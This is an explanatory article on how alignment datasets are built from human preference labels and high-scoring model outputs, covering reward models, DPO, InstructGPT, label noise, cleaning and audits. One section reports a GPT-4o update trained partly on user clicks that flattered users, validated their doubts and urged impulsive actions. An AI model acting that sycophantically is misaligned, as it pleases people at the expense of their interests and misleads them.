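# Building alignment datasets from refined human feedback and from high-scoring model outputs

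## What are the two sources, and what is made from them?

An alignment dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train a language model to behave as intended. Developers first train the model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text. They need an alignment dataset because the resulting base model does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with "What is the capital of Germany?" Further training on an alignment dataset gets it to answer "Paris".

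The examples in these datasets have two main sources. Refined human feedback consists of people's ratings, choices, edits or comments, which developers filter, combine or correct before training. High-scoring outputs are model responses that developers kept because an automatic scorer rated them highly. Both are imperfect measures of what people want. Labellers misread things and disagree with each other, and an automatic scorer is usually trained on such labellers' judgments and makes additional errors.

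### Instruction data and preference pairs

Developers make two products from these sources. The first, instruction data, consists of prompts, each paired with one response for the model to imitate. Training on this data is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). At each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next. Developers normally train the model only on the response tokens, so it learns to answer prompts rather than write them. SFT treats every response in the dataset as correct, and the data doesn't show what to avoid or which of two acceptable answers is better.

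A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked "chosen" (better) and the other "rejected" (worse). Labellers can also rank a longer list of responses, which developers then split into pairs. A ranking of four responses yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.

One use of preference pairs is to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score for quality. It is typically a language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a number. Training rests on an old statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

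loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the score, log is the natural logarithm, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

If the reward model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1.5. The model's estimated probability that a labeller would make this choice is then σ(1.5), or about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.18 and the loss would rise to 1.70. The correction to the scores would also be about four and a half times as large.

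The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both would change nothing. The loss also compares only responses to the same prompt, so a score of 3 on a cooking question and a 2 on a legal one don't show that the cooking answer is better.

Some developers skip the training and use an LLM judge, an ordinary language model that they prompt to rate or compare responses.

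Once the reward model is trained, the older recipe uses it for reinforcement learning (RL). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for responses similar to those it was trained on.

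Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can train on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without RL. Their derivation of direct preference optimization (DPO) begins with the goal that RL pursues: high reward, minus a constant β times the drift from the starting model. The model that best meets this goal has a known form. It multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solved for the reward, the formula gives β times the log of the new probability over the old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses in a pair share their prompt, so that awkward term cancels, and the rest goes straight into the reward-model loss:

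loss = −log σ( β log[p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)] )

Here p is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and p₀ is the probability it assigned at the start. Training shifts probability from rejected responses to chosen ones, most strongly for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was at least as good as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue.

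DPO lets developers train directly on preference pairs, but it doesn't make the pairs more accurate. It relies on the same Bradley–Terry assumption, and developers may still use a reward model beforehand to decide which response to mark as chosen. The derivation also fits best when the paired responses come from the starting model. On-policy data are responses sampled from the model in training or a very recent version of it.

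### InstructGPT and FeedME

OpenAI's early assistants show how these parts fit together. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how the company turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors did the human work, mostly on prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's service. The project had three steps:

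1. Contractors wrote demonstrations, meaning model answers in the old sense of the phrase, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on a set of about 13,000 prompts with these responses.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses that models had written. OpenAI trained a reward model on all the pairs that the rankings implied.
3. OpenAI ran PPO on about 31,000 prompts. Nobody wrote or ranked anything for this step, and the reward model supplied every score.

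Labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and when the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. These results reflect the labellers' own tastes. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure aligns the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

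According to a footnote in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI trained the models that customers could use on the same human feedback but with "a similar but slightly different training method". Hardly anyone noticed, and outsiders went on assuming that RL had produced text-davinci-002, one of the best known of these models. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is largely an apology for spreading this mistake.

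OpenAI later published an index of its models, in which it called the method FeedME. The page is no longer online, but an appendix to *Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models for Instruction Controllable Summarization* (2023) preserves the entries for text-davinci-002 and its successor. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which cited the index while it was online, spells out the name as "Feedback Made Easy". FeedME was plain SFT on a mixture of human-written demonstrations and model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 this way, then used a reward model and PPO for text-davinci-003.

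FeedME combines features of both sources. People scored the samples, as in human feedback, but models wrote many of them, and samples entered the dataset because they scored highly. Replacing the labellers with a reward model gives the standard way to produce high-scoring outputs. The main benefit is volume, since a labeller has to read each response and a reward model can score millions overnight, but the change also removes a person who might have noticed that a polished answer was wrong.

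OpenAI's one-line definition omits how many samples the labellers read, how many passed, and which models wrote them. Jan Leike, one of the leads of the team behind InstructGPT, partly answered the last question. A commenter under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* quotes him as saying that the samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. So text-davinci-002 learned to imitate the highest-rated outputs of earlier models, including any habits that labellers had not marked down.

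Text-davinci-002 learned from responses that people had scored, and text-davinci-003 from a reward model's scores. Scale, a data company that supplied OpenAI with human feedback, compared the two. According to its *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, text-davinci-003 was much better at rhyme and at sorting reviews without examples, and its outputs were about 65% longer on identical prompts. When Scale requested one-sentence summaries, text-davinci-003 averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. This is weak evidence about training methods, since OpenAI never published the training data for either model and other things may have changed between them. Nobody can rerun the test, because OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set the retirement of both models for 4 January 2024. Still, one would expect longer answers if the reward model favored length.

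### Why developers stopped writing the answers

The InstructGPT method began with people writing thousands of responses. Within a couple of years, writing responses had become the smaller part of the work. One reason is that, as Rafailov and colleagues note, judgements about which response is better are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Someone who could not write a clear explanation of compound interest can often tell which of two explanations is clearer.

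*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta began with public instruction data but found much of it too uniform and of poor quality. Results improved notably when Meta set aside millions of those examples in favour of far fewer written by its own vendors' annotators, though the choice of vendor still made a marked difference to the finished model. Meta stopped at 27,540 of these examples. Its researchers had compared the human responses in 180 of them with the fine-tuned model's responses and were surprised to find that the model's were often competitive. Meta then moved its annotation effort to preference labels.

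The check is limited evidence. It covered well under 1% of the examples, and the researchers judged by eye and reported the model's responses as "often competitive" without giving a figure. It also doesn't show that the model had surpassed the annotators, because it had just learned from them. But the check was informative enough to help Meta decide whether to pay for more writing of the same kind. If a model can already produce responses about as good as those in its instruction data, another thousand such responses will teach it little, but it can still learn something from judgements about which of its own responses is better.

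Meta then collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. Annotators wrote a prompt, saw two responses from different versions of the model, picked one and marked how much better it was. Meta trained reward models on these choices and used them for best-of-n selection, which means sampling n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. Developers, including Meta, often call this rejection sampling. The winning responses became new instruction data. The pipeline thus combined human feedback with model outputs. People chose between responses, and the model wrote nearly all of them.

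Datasets have since grown much larger. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT's release, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples were the state of the art. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, most of them from other models, and about a million on-policy preference pairs. To train its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek sampled responses from a late checkpoint of the same model and filtered them into an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples. Paying people to write that many examples would be very expensive, and Lambert thinks large synthetic datasets now also work best on most tasks.

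### One prompt, four responses

The choice of source changes the dataset. In an invented example, a user asks, "How long do hard-boiled eggs keep in the fridge?" The right answer is about a week. A model writes four responses, labellers rate them from 1 to 7, and a reward model scores them.

| Response | Text | Length | Human rating | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "About a week, peeled or unpeeled. Bin any that sat out for more than two hours." | 16 words | 7 | 1.8 |
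| B | Opens with the right answer, adds headed sections on containers, freezing and nutrition, then wrongly claims that peeled eggs last two weeks | 240 words | 4 | 2.6 |
| C | "A week." | 2 words | 5 | 0.4 |
| D | "About a month, the same as raw eggs." | 8 words | 1 | −1.2 |

The human ratings rank the responses A, C, B, D, which gives six preference pairs. The reward model orders four of these pairs the same way. Both of its mistakes come from overrating B, the long response.

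A developer collecting instruction data under the FeedME rule keeps A, the only response with a 7. Best-of-n selection by reward-model score keeps B, even though the reward model was right about most of the pairs. The next model, trained on B, then learns to imitate a 240-word reply to a one-line question, including the false sentence about peeled eggs.

Human labels on these four responses could help repair the reward model. Training it on the pair with A chosen and D rejected would change little, since the scores are already 3.0 apart in the right direction and the loss is only 0.05. The pair with C chosen and B rejected has a loss of 2.3, so training on it would push B's inflated score down strongly.

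Errors can do less harm in preference pairs than in instruction data. If the developer marks the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, B is chosen over D, and the labellers would agree. The pair teaches the model to prefer a mostly correct answer to a wrong one, but it also teaches the model to prefer a 240-word answer to an eight-word one.

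## How reliable are human preference labels, and how are they cleaned?

Two people who compare the same pair of responses often disagree about which is better. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

How Anthropic chose its workers probably contributed to the low agreement. It reviewed the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of its data and kept those who wrote the most sophisticated and varied dialogues, on the theory that good writers would be good judges. It never filtered workers for agreement. The agreement figure also comes from only about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample.

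OpenAI's figures are higher. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time, and researchers only 73%. For InstructGPT, a separate group of labellers who had produced none of the training data agreed 77% of the time. Careful people seem to agree about 70–80% of the time when they compare two plausible texts.

### Correcting for chance

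Raw percentages flatter annotators when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators compare 100 pairs of responses. Each picks the left-hand response 50 times, and they agree on 75 pairs. They would agree on about 50 by chance, so κ = (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5. Now suppose they label 100 responses as harmful or harmless, and each calls 90 of them harmless. Random labeling at those rates would give 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82% agreement. If they agree on 85, κ is only 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17, even though raw agreement is higher than in the first task.

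Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. If choices split evenly between left and right, Anthropic's 63% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.26 and OpenAI's 72% to 0.44.

Crowdworkers can do worse than a language model on this kind of measure. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support their users' agency, collected ratings of 900 responses from 468 crowdworkers, about five per response. Measured by α, another chance-corrected coefficient, a worker's agreement with the mean rating of the other workers averaged 0.32, while OpenAI's o3, as an LLM judge, reached 0.58 against the mean human rating. When the researchers read cases where o3 and the humans disagreed, they tended to side with o3. The workers may have rushed or lacked knowledge of the subject. However, the researchers were not neutral, since they had designed the judge's instructions.

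If two people's labels agree 72% of the time, each person is right about 83% of the time, assuming that every comparison has a right answer and that both people find it independently and equally often. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.83² + 0.17², or about 72%, of cases. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three people would be right about 92% of the time and would match a fourth person about 78% of the time. When OpenAI took the most common label from three labellers on its summaries, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%, close to the predicted 78%.

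The calculation doesn't show whether the "right answer" is anything more than the majority's taste. In the same project, researchers' agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, which suggests that many disagreements are oversights. But some researchers may have simply deferred to more confident colleagues.

### Errors that annotators share

Voting helps with mistakes that people make independently, but not with a mistake that most of them make. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an early example. OpenAI trained summarisation models on 60,000 comparisons, in each of which a labeller picked the best of four samples, and the models learned to copy sentences from the source text. Only 2.5% of the sentences in their summaries of news articles were new, compared with 96.7% in the human-written reference summaries.

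OpenAI told the labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. A copied sentence is almost always accurate, and a labeller in a hurry can recognise one at a glance. The labellers even preferred the first three sentences of an article to the human-written summary of it, a preference OpenAI's researchers thought was wrong. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that in early four-way comparisons of this kind, researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, against 25% for chance, but with the labellers only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task.

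Training on the labels made the models' news summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 29 of 30 copied summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the model before this training. The labellers had rewarded what the instructions mentioned, using the easiest method available.

Confident wording also sways annotators, and clearer instructions may not fix that. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors they saw, and the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive responses. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

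In a separate test, Hosking and colleagues compared overall quality scores with marks for ten specific kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality, but assertiveness could raise the scores, or good answers may sound more assertive.

When the researchers slipped in responses to the wrong prompt, workers rated them lower over 97% of the time, so inattention doesn't explain these results. But workers also marked those responses as less factual, even though answering the wrong prompt doesn't make a statement false. Their general impression of a response seems to have influenced their specific judgments.

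Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but they still often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, even though they could have checked the links by clicking them.

Annotators for more recent datasets show milder habits of this kind. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. They may favour whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025), which describes the next dataset in the series, used two annotation companies. One company's annotators mostly called a response "better" than its rival, while the other's more often hedged. The companies handled different kinds of prompts, so the gap isn't only due to how their annotators use the rating scale, but "slightly better"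 may still mean different things from different workforces.

### Do annotators have the preferences they report?

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences and report them with some error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that annotators often have no preference to report. They start from survey research. In the 1960s Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave essentially random answers. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes when they come from people who have no opinion and want to be cooperative. In other cases people form an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording emphasizes, which is why "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

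Annotators may also interpret the question differently. One may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another consistently takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers have put great effort into combining annotators' answers and hardly any into checking what those answers measure. If an answer expresses no preference, training harder on it only fits the model more closely to measurement error.

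In the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets, where people give ratings from 0 to 100, some people rated the same or very similar content more than once. Their ratings were inconsistent, meaning at least 15 points apart, in 20% of 683 such cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls a harmfulness rating of 100, and gave the same request in different words a 0.

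The errors also leaned toward underrating harm. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person had given an identical prompt and response clearly different scores, and they classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes. Because all 44 cases were already known to be inconsistent, the figure is little evidence of how common non-attitudes are among labels in general. The classification also depends partly on what was being rated. A changed rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because people have little reason to hold a view about a greeting, but careless clicking would produce the same ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist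 among annotators who pass attention checks.

A bigger limitation is that these are ratings, while most alignment datasets rely on choices between two responses. Someone can give a response 70 today and 90 tomorrow and still prefer it to the same alternative on both days. Some evidence suggests that choices contain information that ratings miss. In HelpSteer2-Preference, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses is sometimes a more direct task. They also point out that the most widely used datasets rarely have the same person judge the same thing twice, so nobody can check how stable those choices are.

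The link between consistency and strict judgments may partly be an artifact of the rating scale. An annotator who rates nearly every prompt at 100 will look very consistent, because ratings at the end of the scale have little room to vary. If so, removing "inconsistent" annotators would partly mean removing people with moderate views. The researchers also didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, so we don't know whether the filtering would help.

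The argument looks strong for questions about harm, politics or tone, but weak when one response is plainly better, a case in which Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expect stable preferences. Developers could check how far it applies to their own data by showing a small share of pairs to the same annotator twice.

### Labels from user clicks

Paid annotators are expensive, but a company with a popular chatbot can get labels from its users for free. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

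According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, as OpenAI notes, but a thumbs-up may mean only that the user enjoyed the answer. Users click soon after reading, and those who receive bad advice find out later, if at all. OpenAI admitted in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

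OpenAI's checks had the same weakness as its training data. It gave the new model to a small number of users, and measures such as their clicks and side-by-side preferences suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the model.

This is the company's own early assessment, and it includes no experiment that separates the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes. The episode is good evidence that a model can please the people who rate it and still be worse for them, but much weaker evidence about how much of the damage the clicks caused.

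### Annotators who use language models

Contractors paid for human judgment sometimes use AI instead. In September 2026, Cox reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple contractors working to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Their task was to assess users' prompts and the chatbot's responses, according to Scottish Legal News' summary of the story, *And finally… slop to it*.

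Nobody knows how often crowdworkers use language models to label preferences. The best recent figures concern written answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text responses from crowdworkers. Of these, 44 had noticed responses written by a language model. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases. Nine of the 155 said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

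The researchers mostly spotted AI use from the style of the writing and from suspiciously fast work. Style is no help with a preference label, which is a single click. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose a statistical test instead:

1. The developer has a language model answer the same questions as the workers.
2. The developer groups together the questions on which the model gave the same answer, say "response 1".
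3. Within the group, the developer measures how often a worker agrees with a colleague on the same question, then subtracts how often the worker's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different question.

If a worker copies the model, they answer "response 1" to every question in the group. Their answers match colleagues' answers to different questions as often as to the same question, so they score about zero. A worker who reads the responses agrees with other careful workers more often on the same question than on different ones, and so scores above zero.

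Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two real labelling datasets to which they added simulated cheaters. It worked well against workers who copied a model or answered at random on some questions. Their theory gives less protection against workers who read the responses and then combine their own view with the model's.

Copying from chatbots is a particular problem because workers who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with each other. A developer who judges label quality by agreement will then mistake their labels for high-quality ones.

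Openly offering AI help has a similar effect. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled subjective material, some of them with a language model's suggestions on screen. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. When the researchers graded the model against these assisted labels, its accuracy score for one label rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. A dataset produced this way may mostly reflect the model's judgments, even if a human entered every label.

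### Cleaning a dataset step by step

HelpSteer3-Preference, an open dataset of 40,476 response pairs from the chip company Nvidia, is an example of how developers deal with unreliable labels. Cleaning started with the recruitment of more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Those who judged science questions needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed work experience in software. Nvidia encouraged annotators to search the internet, for instance to check facts, but forbade them to use language models.

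The labels then went through these steps:

1. Three to five annotators compare each pair independently. They choose a score from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no option for a tie, or they mark neither response as valid. They also write a sentence or two to justify the choice.
2. Nvidia removes the pair if even one annotator marked neither response as valid.
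3. Nvidia keeps the three scores that lie closest together and discards the others.
4. If those three scores still span more than two points, Nvidia removes the pair.
5. Nvidia averages the three scores and rounds to the nearest whole number. A result of 0 counts as a tie. Ties stay in the published dataset, but Nvidia leaves them out when it trains reward models.

The table applies steps 3 to 5 to four pairs. The second and third sets of scores come from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, who used nearly the same procedure for HelpSteer2-Preference, and the other two are invented.

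| Annotators' scores | Closest three | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −2, 1, 3 | −3, −2, −2 | Average −2.33, so response 1 is better (−2) |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Span of 4, so the pair is out |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | Average −0.33, so a tie (0), unused in training |
| −3, −3, 2, 2, 3 | 2, 2, 3 | Average 2.33, so response 2 is better (2) |

Wang, Zeng and colleagues report a κ of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, far higher than the earlier figures in this section. But they used a weighted κ, which counts large disagreements more heavily, and calculated it after filtering. In HelpSteer2, filtering raised κ from 0.489 for the raw labels to 0.843 when the team kept the three closest scores and dropped pairs with a wide span, and to 0.878 when they also removed ties.

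Some of that rise is automatic. If five annotators each chose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three would match, so keeping the three most similar votes would always produce perfect agreement. The later figures therefore mostly reflect the filter rather than how well people agree about responses, which the κ of 0.489 measures.

The filtering is also expensive. HelpSteer2 discarded 10% of its tasks under the span rule and 22% of the remainder because of ties, about 30% in total, after paying several people to judge each task.

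It is unclear whether cleaning preference labels produces better reward models. On a hard set of chat comparisons, reward models trained on three older and noisier datasets got no more than 60% right, while a model trained on HelpSteer2 got more than 80%. But these datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and annotators, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* cites an early finding that leaving out low-confidence samples generally didn't help reward-model training. This is plausible because a pair that splits people evenly is still informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it implies that the two responses should get about the same score.

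Developers can also keep weak preferences and give them less weight. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the usual reward-model loss by the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

loss = −m log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, from 91.5% to 92.7%. An alternative that required a larger score gap for stronger preferences left accuracy at 91.5%.

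The last row of the table illustrates a common objection to agreement filters. Two of the five annotators thought response 1 was much better, but the final label is a clear win for response 2 and doesn't record the disagreement. If the question concerned politics or tone, the filter has removed a minority's preference. It can also remove correct judgments of fact. If response 1 was accurate and response 2 was confidently wrong, the two outliers may have been the only annotators who looked up the answer. Hosking and colleagues' results make that quite plausible. The other three may even have relied on a chatbot to choose.

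Nvidia defends its rule by arguing that very large disagreements suggest a task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. This is often fair, and an average of −3 and 3 would be a useless label. But the rule treats a stable minority view, a correct outlier and a careless click the same way. Asking the same annotators again would distinguish these cases better than comparing annotators with each other, because someone who gives the same unpopular answer twice probably means it. In factual disputes, a reviewer can also check the written justifications to see whether the outlier had a reason.

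### Flipping and smoothing suspected errors

Some developers try to correct doubtful labels instead of discarding the pairs. Label flipping swaps the chosen and rejected responses when a label looks backwards. Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain.

Random labelling mistakes do limited damage. If 90% of people would prefer a certain response and annotators choose the wrong one by accident 20% of the time, the share of labels in its favour drops to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. The better response still gets most of the labels, though the score gap that a reward model learns shrinks from about 2.2 to 1.0. More labels make the estimate of this gap more precise, but if most annotators share a bias towards the worse response, they also make the model more likely to score that response higher.

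Smoothing mainly prevents overconfidence. Let d be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and let ε be the suspected share of wrong labels. The loss becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d)

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the score gap d grows, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart even when the label is wrong. With ε set to 0.1, the loss is lowest at d = 2.2, where the model gives the chosen response a 90% chance of winning. If the gap grows beyond that, training pulls the scores back together, and it does this for every pair because the formula does not identify which labels are wrong.

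Flipping requires knowing which labels are wrong, and developers usually rely on a model to identify them. If a reward model, or preferably several trained separately, scores the rejected response far above the chosen one, the developer swaps the two. In the boiled-egg example from the previous section, the reward model scored the long, partly false answer 2.2 points above "A week.", which the labellers had correctly preferred. A flipping rule would reverse their choice, and a reward model trained on the result would favour long answers even more. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 would do much less harm here, because it keeps the label and weakens its correction to the scores by only about a ninth.

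"Flipping" sometimes refers to a different technique. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues added copies of their pairs with the responses in reverse order and the labels changed to match. This stops a judge that reads both responses together from learning to favour the second position, but it does not correct labels that were already wrong.

### Auditing finished datasets

Many developers download preference datasets that someone else has already cleaned. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) audited five popular ones by scoring every response with an independent reward model. In four of the datasets, the chosen response outscored the rejected one in only 70–80% of pairs. The rate was higher in the fifth, which contained only code, where bugs and missing features make the worse response easier to spot. Only some of the labels came from people. Among those four datasets, human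 annotators rated the responses in HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback.

Djuhera and colleagues then assembled a new dataset from all five. They kept pairs with well-written prompts in which the reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen response a fairly high score. A Llama model trained on the resulting 170,000 pairs had an average benchmark score of 54.2, against 54.0 with Tülu 3's preference data, the best existing dataset, and did worse on coding and instruction following. The filter had removed too many useful examples of ordinary tasks. After the team added 17,000 maths and coding pairs, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs with less polished prompts, the average rose to 56.0. The final dataset was 30% smaller than Tülu 3's and gave better results with all eight models they tried. Since it drew on five sources, the improvement can't all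 be attributed to filtering.

Audits can also find features that identify the rejected response without any judgement of its quality. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports one in Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a popular dataset for training reward models. In about 30% of the dataset, mainly maths and code, every rejected response contained a stray formatting token of the sort that marks the start of a turn in a conversation, and no chosen response did. The rejected responses in this part also tended to run over several turns, while the chosen ones had a single turn.

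A reward model could classify all those pairs correctly from the token alone, without learning anything about maths. Its accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source would still look excellent. Chen and colleagues left that whole part out of their training data. Counting which tokens appear on only one side of the pairs would have exposed the problem, and it takes almost no compute.

Test sets can have the same fault. Wang, Zeng and colleagues stopped using RewardBench partly because its correct maths answers are in one format and its incorrect ones in another. Small gains on that benchmark, including the one from weighting preferences by strength, therefore deserve some caution.

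When a reward model is used to audit labels, the reward model may be wrong rather than the label. If the labels and the reward model each got a random 15% of pairs wrong, they would agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, which is in the middle of the range that Djuhera and colleagues found. So a 25% mismatch could mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, or 15% of them, or none. The team repeated part of the audit with a second reward model and got similar results, but two models trained on similar preferences can make the same errors.

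A reward model may be more reliable than a single annotator. Anthropic's largest reward model matched the choices of the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels. Training on tens of thousands of choices probably averages out individual mistakes, but it doesn't remove errors that annotators share. The same model scored a fluent but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance.

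For this reason, developers should recheck mismatched pairs rather than delete them automatically. They can send these pairs to people with the time and expertise to check them. This will miss pairs where the annotators and the reward model both favored a confident but wrong response, so developers also need to recheck a random sample of the pairs on which the two agreed.

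## What do human corrections and written criticism add to a simple choice?

A preference pair records which of two responses is better, but not why. Suppose a labeller prefers response A from the boiled-egg example, a correct 16-word answer, to response B, a 240-word answer with a false sentence about peeled eggs. The labeller may have objected to the false sentence, the length, the headings or the advice on freezing. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that paired responses can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with the preference. Training lowers the probability of all of B, including the parts that were fine.

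Suppose the labeller instead corrects B, changing "two weeks" to "a week". The developer marks the corrected version as chosen and the original as rejected. The two responses differ only in the fault, so DPO concentrates on it. The log probability of a response is a sum with one term per token, and the DPO loss subtracts the rejected response's sum from the chosen one's. Terms before the correction are identical in both sums and cancel, while later terms cancel only approximately because the text before them differs slightly.

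The corrected pair doesn't teach brevity, though, since both versions run to about 240 words.

*RL4F* (2023), a paper on repairing model outputs, distinguishes choices and ratings from two richer forms of human feedback, written criticism and direct corrections. These can identify the fault in an output, but they take longer to give than a choice or rating.

### Llama 3's edited responses

Meta collected preferences for Llama 3 much as it had for Llama 2, but added an editing step. After picking the better of two responses, annotators could improve it, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it revise its own response. Some prompts therefore had three responses, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last.

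The three ranked responses (edited, chosen and rejected) give three pairs. The edited and chosen responses differ mainly in whatever the annotator improved, while the edited and rejected ones should have the widest gap in quality. The edit is especially useful when both original responses are poor, because a choice between them identifies only the less bad one. This problem occurs in popular datasets such as UltraFeedback, where models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses, according to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate those responses could make it worse.

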